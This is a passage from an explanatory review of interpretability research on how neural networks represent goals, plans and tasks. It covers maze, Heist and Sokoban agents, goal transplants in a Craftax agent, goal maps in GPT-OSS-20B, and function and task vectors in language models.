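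Subtracting the top-right vector, however, did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that adding the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should have lowered that priority. The vector may instead make the network respond as if there were an open path to the extreme corner, just as the cheese vector affects whether it responds to cheese. Subtracting it would then do little in a maze without such a path.

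When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. They were surprised that the two changes did not interfere with each other. They gave examples but did not measure how often the combination works. Ignoring the cheese and going to the corner are also compatible aims, so this is an easier test than combining goals that conflict.

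These experiments show half of a double dissociation. The mouse can still navigate to the corner after the cheese content is removed, but nobody has found components whose removal stops it from seeking the corner while it still seeks cheese. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a separable cheese goal than for a separable corner goal.

Turner also tested the cheese-vector method on the other 14 networks in the series, after giving an 80% probability that it would clearly work in at least seven. It worked in nearly all 14. The network with n = 1 never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove, and the result for n = 2 was ambiguous because that network rarely did.

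### The search for the gate

Mini and colleagues inferred from the mouse's choices that the network selects between the two goals, but they did not find a gate between them. They left it to later work to explain how the network's circuits interact to produce a decision.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, one of two follow-up studies of the same network, compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese began with a move up in one and a move right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was far more active when the route went up. Other channels corresponded to other directions, such as channel 73 for moving right.

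These channels reliably indicated the direction of the cheese only in mazes like those used in training. When channel 73 was highly active at the decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time. The cheese was in that direction in 98% of mazes with cheese in the 5 × 5 corner, but in only 33% of those with cheese elsewhere. In most of the remaining mazes, moving right led towards the top-right corner.

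The study then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where moving up is usually a mistake. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%, which confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. But the same channel guides the mouse to the cheese in training mazes, so it is better described as a mechanism shared by both goals than as a representation of the corner goal.

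The study suggests that many components each push the mouse in a direction and that the final layers add up these pushes, so the mouse goes to whichever destination has more support. Filan described similar competing drives in the AXRP interview, but the study did not test how the final layers combine the channels.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports that in mazes without walls, cheese strongly affected the mouse's preferred direction when it was nearby but had little effect farther away. Yet probes on nearly every layer could detect whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. The presence of cheese changed activations in later layers more when the mouse was close to it.

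This looks more like late selection than early suppression, because information about distant cheese reaches the later layers without much affecting the choice, but the study did not intervene on those layers to check whether the network uses the information. In mazes without walls or cheese, the mouse headed for the top-right corner only from near the edges and showed no clear direction in the middle. A network with an explicit target in the corner should have steered towards it from everywhere, so the result favours a looser tendency to head that way, although mazes without walls are unlike anything in the network's training.

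The network may not have a separate gate. Its final layers can give different weights to activity at different locations, so they could respond more strongly to cheese near the top-right corner than to cheese elsewhere. The cheese's location would then be both the goal content and part of the context signal, and an experimenter could not change one without affecting the other. Agents that must visit several targets in turn allow a cleaner test, because the current target can change while the maze stays the same.

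## How agents with several targets mark the current one

In Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze game, the agent collects up to three keys to open locks on its way to a gem. It always collects the keys in the order blue, green, red, and its target changes each time it picks one up.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a 2026 summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network that mastered this game. The network has 5 convolutional layers, compared with the maze network's 15, and trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of new levels. When the researcher removed all the locks, the keys were useless and the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still collected the blue key first, as it had learned to do, about 93% of the time.

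### The same channels for every target

To see how the network represents each target, the researcher placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with one item at the end of an arm. At every step of a single run, they made four versions of the picture, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem in the same place, and recorded the network's activity for each. In this design, called a "parallel rollout", the maze and the agent's position are identical in all four versions, so any difference in activity comes from the item.

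Mini and colleagues found that the maze network had channels dedicated to the cheese, but the Heist network mostly used the same channels for all four items, at different levels of activity. The researcher averaged each channel over the whole maze and tracked that average through the run. The curves for the four items rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a, but they were offset from one another.

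The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the agent made the same moves through the same maze in every version. The gaps between the curves are more informative, but each picture contained only one item, so the gaps could reflect which item was present rather than which one the network was pursuing.

The researcher therefore tested whether changing the level changes the agent's choice. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm, they added the same number δ to every activation in a layer:

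z′ = z + δ

This is a steering vector whose entries are all equal, so it contains no information about where any item is.

| Layer | δ | Item collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

In the first layer, conv1a, the best offset sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time. At extreme offsets, the agent more often failed to collect anything, but otherwise it navigated well, so the machinery shared between targets mostly kept working when the target changed. Other steering methods, including vectors like those from the maze experiments, gave much less precise control. However, the researcher could not predict which offset would lead to which item and had to try many values.

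### Marking the places still to visit

The researcher followed the channels through whole episodes, which helped explain the offsets. Average activity jumped each time the agent collected an item. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 by the end. Activity was strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and it went to nearly zero around an item once the agent had collected it.

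To test whether the agent uses these marks, the researcher set the activity to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, even though nothing blocked the other three. It avoided the zeroed arms whichever items they held, so the marks seem to represent places rather than particular items. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

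The researcher calls the mechanism "spatial gating" and describes the negative activity in two ways, as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future objectives. The result of the clamping test fits only the first description. If negative activity suppressed a target, setting that activity to zero should have attracted the agent to the target, but the agent stayed away.

The marks also cover all the remaining targets, so they do not explain why the agent goes to the blue key first. They are closer to goal content than to a gate. The overall level of activity is a better candidate for the context signal, because it changes as the agent progresses. Raising it makes the activity resemble a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. This would explain why the agent switches to green at +4.8.

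This explanation fails for the red key. Lowering the activity should make the game look as if it had barely begun, but in conv4a it sent the agent to the last key in the sequence. In conv2a, a positive offset had that effect. The researcher suggests that the signal might wrap around, but has no firm explanation. The gate, which would turn the level of activity into a choice of key, has therefore not been identified.

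### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The researcher also trained linear probes to read the current target and the direction the agent should move. The layers whose names begin with "fc" are fully connected, so each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
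| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The target is easiest to read in the convolutional layers, and the direction in fc2, which suggests that the network identifies a target and then works out how to reach it. But the keys always come in the same order, so those left in the picture reveal the current target. A probe could score well by detecting which keys remain, even if the network does not represent any of them as its goal.

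The probe's score of 20% on conv1a is also odd, because individual channels there detect particular items with more than 90% accuracy: five detect blue keys, five red keys and three the gem. A probe on the whole layer receives all of these channels, so the low score probably reflects a problem with fitting the probe. These channels also show that the network has specialised item detectors, at least in its first layer, and mixes their signals later.

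The later channels might look shared only because each one combines several separate signals, as the two neurons in the earlier example combined task and colour. A sparse autoencoder can help check this because it can often separate signals that single units mix. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher trained five on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent performed about as well with the rebuilt activity as with the original. The features still did not correspond to separate items, and a single feature could redirect the agent to several items.

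This supports the finding that the network reuses channels, but these autoencoders processed each location separately, so they could have missed a feature that spans several locations.

The redirection experiments set one location in a channel or feature to different values, and different ranges of values sent the agent to different items. Most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, a weakness the researcher acknowledges. Such edits show what the weights can do, but not necessarily how the network normally chooses an item. The uniform offsets also push activity outside its usual range and may work through a different pathway from normal selection.

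The clamping test is stronger evidence because zero is close to what the network normally produces around an item that the agent has already collected. Most of the results come from one of the 60 versions of the network that the researcher saved during training. The negative marks also appeared in other versions, but the roles of individual channels shifted.

### Is a plan the same as a goal?

An experimenter can redirect an agent by changing its goal or by changing only its plan. Suppose a driver wants to reach the station and plans to take the second left. If that road is closed, the plan is useless, but the driver still wants to reach the station and so has a reason to look for another route.

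Abel and Ho show that plans and goals also combine differently. In their example, a rat might want a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. The best route to the big cheese bends one way in the first case and the other way in the second. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. If the rat combined the two goals first, it would plan a route that collects all three cheeses. In symbols,

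π\*(A) ⊕ π\*(B) ≠ π\*(A ⊕ B)

where π\* is the best behaviour for a goal and ⊕ combines two goals or two behaviours. An experimenter who adds a second goal to an agent should therefore see it find a sensible new route, which need not happen after adding a second plan.

*High-level interpretability* treats information about a target's location as part of an agent's internal objective if the agent uses it in its criterion for choosing actions. An overseer who could read this information might identify the target before the agent reached it. But a decoded plan would allow the same prediction, so predicting the destination does not prove that the overseer has found a goal.

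### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Two groups studied recurrent convolutional networks that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning the networks had no built-in component for predicting the effects of their actions. Each network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move.

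In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never".

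The probes did far better than similar probes that received the picture of the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was still improving its plan.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan by editing the network's activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route and a direction that pointed the agent or a box along the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of levels for the agent's route and 56% to 81% for a box's route, compared with 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% for random directions of similar size.

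This is good causal evidence for a plan but not for a changed goal, because the agent was still putting boxes on targets.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. In some channels, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

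Changing the box-movement channels made the agent take a different action that the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of cases. Using the corresponding probe directions worked in 82.5%. The gap was larger for the agent's own movements, where the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and the probe directions in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but do not drive the agent's behaviour.

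The network builds its plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, those directions inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. This inhibition acts as a gate between plans for the same goal, rather than between goals.

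The network can also store a plan for later. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, long-term path channels hold the second move until the first is finished, and then short-term channels take over. Only the short-term channels compete, so the stored plan does not interfere with the current one. This is similar to the output gate in models of working memory.

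### Does any part of the network hold the objective?

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque and colleagues on the same research, lists the rewards: +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, −0.1 for every step and +10 for solving the level. An explicit objective inside the network might be a signal that ranks possible plans by something like the sum of these rewards.

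Eight channels mainly mark the locations of targets, though some mark boxes or the agent. They are goal content in that they help determine where routes should end. They belong to the group of 37 channels whose memory mattered little, but they may still be important, because the targets appear in the network's input at every step.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Targets contribute positive activity and obstacles negative activity, and the competition between routes favours the one with the higher value. But the activity does not include the penalty for each step. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. For example, if a route grows by one square from each end at every stage, a gap of 6 squares closes after three stages and a gap of 10 after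 five. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

They conclude that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence for the search is strong. The objective is harder to locate because it is spread across the channels that mark targets and the connections that start and extend routes, while the preference for short routes is only a consequence of how fast the routes grow. A network can therefore plan without storing its whole objective in one place where an experimenter could replace it. The network was also trained on only one objective, so there is no second one to swap in.

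### Attempts to transplant a goal

*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* describes an attempt to move a goal from one version of a network to another. The agent lives in a 4 × 4 grid with a moving obstacle and three keys, including a blue one and a purple one. During some periods of training, it earns a reward of nearly 1 for taking the blue key and 0.1 for taking any other. During the rest, the purple key earns the high reward. Nothing in the grid indicates which period it is, so the difference between the two goals has to be in the weights.

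By the end of each period, the agent usually earned an average of 0.9 to 0.95 with all ten random seeds, although performance temporarily collapsed with some of them. At the start of training, it had needed more than one period to reach 0.9, so it must have kept something useful when the reward changed. The researcher suspected a modular goal representation, but the agent could also have kept its ability to navigate and avoid the obstacle, and quickly relearned which colour to prefer.

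The plan was to splice the goal from the version that sought one colour into the version that sought the other, or to edit the network so that it collected a colour it had never earned a high reward for. The project had completed only the training stage, so it provides a good setting for the experiment but no evidence that the splice works.

A related project, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, did carry out a transplant. It studied a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researcher first trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but no better than probes given the game's observations directly. Steering the agent with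 the probe directions did not give it a new goal.

The researcher had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. Moving the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most (0.01% to 1% of the total) into the original agent was enough for it to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

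Different rewards changed different but overlapping sets of weights. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a lot, as one might expect for tasks that use similar skills. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

This is some evidence of modularity, but it doesn't show that an experimenter can set the goal freely. The penalty favored changing only a few weights during retraining, and each transplant required training on the new reward first. The researcher found no long-term reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal, and thinks the weights strengthen reflexes, such as gathering coal when it is nearby, which would mean that habits can be modular too.

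### A goal location in a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for goals and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that reasons in text before choosing a move. The model received a text map of a grid, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model handled the intermediate goal of fetching the key and reached the final goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction to reach the goal competes with an association from the model's training, since keys usually help in games. The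 Heist agent's attraction to the blue key looks similar, although its game had required the key.

To find out what the model represents about the grid, the researchers recorded its activity at the last three tokens before it began to reason. They trained probes to predict, from this activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. In 11 × 11 grids, a small nonlinear network was correct for 75.7% of squares and a linear probe for 39.1%, so this information does not seem to lie along simple directions.

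The nonlinear probe recognised between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled nearby squares as the goal. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true location, even in the largest grids. The model thus seems to carry a rough map of where the goal is.

On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were inefficient in the real grid were efficient in the decoded grid. A model can therefore take a bad route because it represents the grid incorrectly, rather than because it has another goal. Overall, though, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded grid did, probably because the researchers had to reduce an imprecise location to a single square.

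By the last tokens before the model gave its move, reasoning had reduced the accuracy of the probes' decoded map from 75% to 60% and made the goal harder to locate, but it had made the next move easier to read. A separate decoder, which predicted up to ten moves at once, got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the activity from before reasoning, but still got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

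The model may replace information about the goal with information about the next move as it reasons. But it can also attend to the map in its prompt and to its own written reasoning, so it does not need to store the goal's location at the tokens the researchers examined.

Arghal and colleagues' preliminary patching experiments are consistent with this. They patched in activity from runs where the goal or the agent was on a different square. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not affect the model's moves. Patching affected them only when it covered all layers at once, at either the map tokens or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activity at the map tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different map, so it reveals little about where the model represents its goal.

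## How language models represent the task they are doing

Arghal and colleagues could not change their language model's moves by patching a single layer at the tokens where probes could decode the goal. A patch that small often works for simpler tasks. Most of the evidence for this comes from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" even though the prompt contains no instruction to name colours.

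In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the examples can affect the answer only through activations. At the final arrow, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and later layers use it to process "Corn". If the examples were "Apple → A, Lime → L" instead, the same weights could produce "C". In the formula a = π(s, g(c)), the examples are the context c and "Corn" is the observation s. The question is whether any activations between the examples and the answer correspond to g(c).

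### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model compresses the examples into a single vector. If S is the set of examples and x the query, the proposal is

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

where T([S, x]) is the model's answer to the full prompt, θ(S) is the task vector, and f is what the later layers do with the vector and the query.

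To test this, they ran models on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and copied the vector for the last arrow at a middle layer. Because the query was a dummy, the vector could not contain the answer to the real query, "Corn →". They then patched the vector into a prompt that contained only "Corn →", so the later layers had no examples to attend to. Across 18 tasks, the patched models kept about 80–90% of their usual accuracy, compared with 10–20% without the examples or the patch.

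The patch can even override examples that demonstrate a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from prompts that turned them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the figures were 77% and 78%. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar switch in a small transformer trained to predict sequences with different transition probabilities. Patching the task vector from one kind of sequence into another made the transformer's predictions follow the probabilities of the first kind.

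### Function vectors, step by step

A vector copied from the residual stream contains everything earlier layers wrote there. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues narrowed the search to attention heads, using a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular component. They used it, for example, to find a vector for antonyms in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads each.

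The researchers first collected prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:". For each head h, they recorded the output a_h at the last token and averaged it over the set P_t of prompts for the task t:

ā_h(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_h(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

Averaging mostly removes what is specific to "clean" or any other query and keeps what the antonym prompts have in common.

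Next, they shuffled the answers, as in "hot: small, big: cold, clean:", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They ran the model on this shuffled prompt p̃, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

effect of h = P(y | p̃, with a_h replaced by ā_h(t)) − P(y | p̃)

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.06. The researchers averaged these effects over prompts and tasks, ranked all 448 heads, and kept the top 10 as a set A. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

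v_t = Σ ā_h(t), summed over the heads h in A

Finally, they gave the model a new prompt with no examples, such as "good:", and added the vector to the last token's state about a third of the way through the model. If the vector works, the model answers "bad". The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
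|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues tested only queries that each model answered correctly after ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. On antonyms alone, GPT-J reached 48.2% without examples when they added the vector, which is built from the selected heads' outputs. It reached 24.3% when they instead added the average of the last token's whole state.

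The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it. The vector contains more than a list of likely answers, because another vector built to favour the same 100 words scored only 4.8% when the prompt had no examples.

The vectors for some tasks can be built by adding and subtracting the vectors for others. Given a list of countries, the vector for "name the capital of the first", plus the vector for "copy the last", minus the vector for "copy the first", should give "name the capital of the last". With this combined vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the task. When the same method was used for translating the last word into French, accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% with examples.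 Adding and subtracting rule inputs had similarly mixed results in the recurrent network that learned 20 tasks.

Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a task that later layers carry out. The vector had little effect when they added it late in the model, which they took as a sign that it depends on nonlinear computation in the later layers. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector directly to produce correct answers instead of extracting one from a model's activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors beat extracted ones at every layer and still had some effect late in the model, and the later layers transformed them in a mostly linear way. Extracted vectors may therefore fail in late layers because of how researchers construct them.

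The trained vectors also show that a vector can make a model perform a task even if it isn't the one the model normally uses. The edits that redirected the Heist agent raised the same problem.

### How the examples add up

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a version of this conjecture from 2025 for function vectors, mainly in the model Gemma 2 2B. They extracted the contribution vᵢ of each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. They then approximated the full function vector v as a weighted sum:

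v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The same weights had to fit a batch of prompts. The weighted sum pointed in almost the same direction as the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means identical directions. Adding the sum to prompts without examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect.

Some examples identify the task better than others. "Cut → cut" fits both "form the past tense" and "copy the word", but "go → went" fits only the first. The researchers built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, the clear ones received 61% of the attention that the function-vector heads gave to examples. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, this fell to 32%, close to the 30% expected if all examples received equal attention. The model seems to compare the examples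 and then favour those that identify the task. Tafazoli and colleagues' monkeys faced a similar problem with objects that fitted both rules.

Further patching showed that the shift improves the function vector mainly by changing how the last token's query matches the examples' keys. Changes in the values, the content that the heads copy, helped less consistently. Queries and keys therefore gate the evidence about which task to do, much as they gated stored symbols in Traylor and colleagues' small transformer. These findings all come from simple word-to-word tasks, and longer reasoning may not decompose as neatly.

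### Heads that work against the answer

Adding up the outputs of several attention heads can hide opposing effects among them. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three small Pythia language models on prompts with four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7", and a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang used two families of rules and classified heads by whether their direct contribution pushed the output towards the correct label ("writers") or away from it ("cancellers"). Across the six combinations of model and rule family, Wang found 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles, with some heads counted in both families.

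Silencing the cancellers raised accuracy on new prompts in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, with one rule family, silencing the writers lowered the log of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the incorrect label's by 0.25. Silencing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and silencing both groups left it almost unchanged. A researcher who silenced all these heads together might therefore wrongly conclude that they had nothing to do with the task.

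However, the models were poor at the task, starting at 55% to 61% correct with two possible labels, so these may be the mechanisms of a partly learned skill. The results also depend on the ablation method. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their mean values instead of zero, accuracy on one rule family rose in all three models, although support for the correct label still fell on average.

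Heads' roles also change with the task. One group of cancellers from the digit task helped the smallest model produce antonyms, so "canceller" describes a head's role in a particular task. Wang selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, so it is unclear how many cancellers contribute to a standard function vector.

### Causing a task and representing it

The attention heads that make a model perform a task are mostly different from those that represent it most abstractly. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each concept as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

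Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads in two ways. The first was causal mediation. The second compared a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and scored the head highly if prompts with the same concept produced similar outputs, whatever their format. The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any model, and zero to four of their top 20. The researchers call the summed outputs of heads from the second ranking a concept vector.

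They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector from each format.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
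|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector encodes the prompt's format as well as the concept. Function vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. This is a mild case, within a single network, of the multiple realisability that Rajcic and Søgaard describe. Removing the direction for a task in one format might leave the network able to do the task in another.

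Concept vectors are more consistent across formats than function vectors, but their effects are weaker. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that is already present rather than start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the task and pass it to the function-vector heads, or might only be a backup.

Other comparisons also find several task representations in one model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies "lexical task heads" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that are largely distinct from its top 20 function-vector heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction method from examples to instructions. According to Opiełka and colleagues, it found that examples and instructions produce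 different causal representations.

### Two sets of heads for the same task

Even the search for heads that can cause a task has more than one answer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, first estimated what each head would normally output at a colon, based on its average attention across a large body of text. They then ranked heads by how far their average output on a task's prompts departed from this estimate:

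r_h = average output on the task's prompts − expected output

This method needs only one run per prompt and no shuffled examples. In GPT-J, it selected four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had used, and the two methods worked equally well. In Gemma 2 2B, it selected heads in earlier layers than causal mediation did, and only two or three of the ten were the same. The next table shows how often Gemma answered correctly without examples after the researchers added a vector built from each set of heads. The "raw" vector is the sum of the heads' average outputs, as in Todd and colleagues' method, and the "deviation" vector is the sum of r_h.

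| Task | Causal heads, raw | Causal heads, deviation | Deviating heads, raw | Deviating heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Translation | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Either set of heads can make the model produce antonyms, so inducing a task from one set does not show that the task is represented only there. The earlier heads may supply information that the later heads use, which would make both sets part of one process.

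A vector can also carry only part of a task. In the much smaller GPT-2, the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city for all 120 test queries, but the city was almost never the right one.

These results do not fit the idea that each task has its own separate module. Todd and colleagues built the vectors for every task from the same 10 heads in GPT-J. Only the heads' outputs differed between tasks, so disabling those heads should damage many tasks at once. If there are modules, they are more likely to be subspaces within shared components, and monkey brains also reuse a subspace across tasks. There is better evidence that tasks can be swapped, because a model given another task's vector can carry out that task on new words. A full test would also remove one task's direction and check that the model can still do the other tasks.

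### Is a task a goal?

One reason to call a task a goal is that, at least in the larger models, a function vector for antonyms meets both conditions for a goal representation, since it represents what the network pursues and competently redirects behaviour. Neuroscientists also use the word "goal" this way. Miller and Cohen, for example, treat naming the colour in the Stroop task as a goal.

One objection is that a goal should persist while an agent works towards it, just as an agent that wants a key still wants it while walking round a wall. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for this persistence in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts alternated questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:". After one complete example, a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks the model was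 doing from the activity at almost any formatting token. But for most tasks, patching activity into a prompt without examples transferred the task only when that activity came from the colon just before the answer.

That vector's effect also often didn't last. When a prompt called for a different operation on each of several words, the vector set up only the first operation. On two tasks that involved counting, vectors from prompts with 32 examples gave less than half the accuracy the model had with the examples themselves.

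This is weaker evidence against a goal than it seems, because a transformer can rebuild a task representation from its prompt when needed. The signal the probe reads throughout the prompt resembles an instruction held in working memory, and the vector at the colon resembles the same instruction after the output gate opens. Li and colleagues find that the two signals partly overlap, but they do not show that one produces the other. They patched one token and one layer at a time, which would miss a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

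The more serious objection is that a goal ranks outcomes, and a task vector may not. An agent that prefers the cheese in a maze to be eaten has a reason to try another route when the first is blocked. The antonym vector makes "bad" more likely than other words after "good", but this does not show that the model prefers any state of the world. In the colour-or-motion task, the cue changed which rule the monkeys followed, but they followed both rules for the same reward. A task vector may likewise specify a means, and swapping it would then leave any ultimate goal the model has unchanged.

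However, some tasks are defined by an outcome, such as "get the key", and a vector for one of these might count as a goal. The experiments so far don't show whether it does, because most of their tasks end after a word or a short phrase. A better test would extract a vector from prompts in which a model fetches a key, then add it to the model's activations in a room with a different layout and a blocked path. If the model found its own way to the key, the vector would specify more than the next response. Single-layer patches failed in Arghal and colleagues' grids, and the counting tasks transferred poorly, which suggests that one vector may not be enough when a model has to track a changing situation.

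Even when the answer is one word, the task does not fully determine how the model responds. A model asked to name a capital can use one stated in the prompt or one learned in training, and a separate direction can control that choice.

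## A single direction that switches a model between context and memory

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is London, then asks what the capital is. A language model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from its training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to ignore the context (the text in the prompt) or to rely only on it, and searched for the activity that makes the model comply. The instruction is the context signal.

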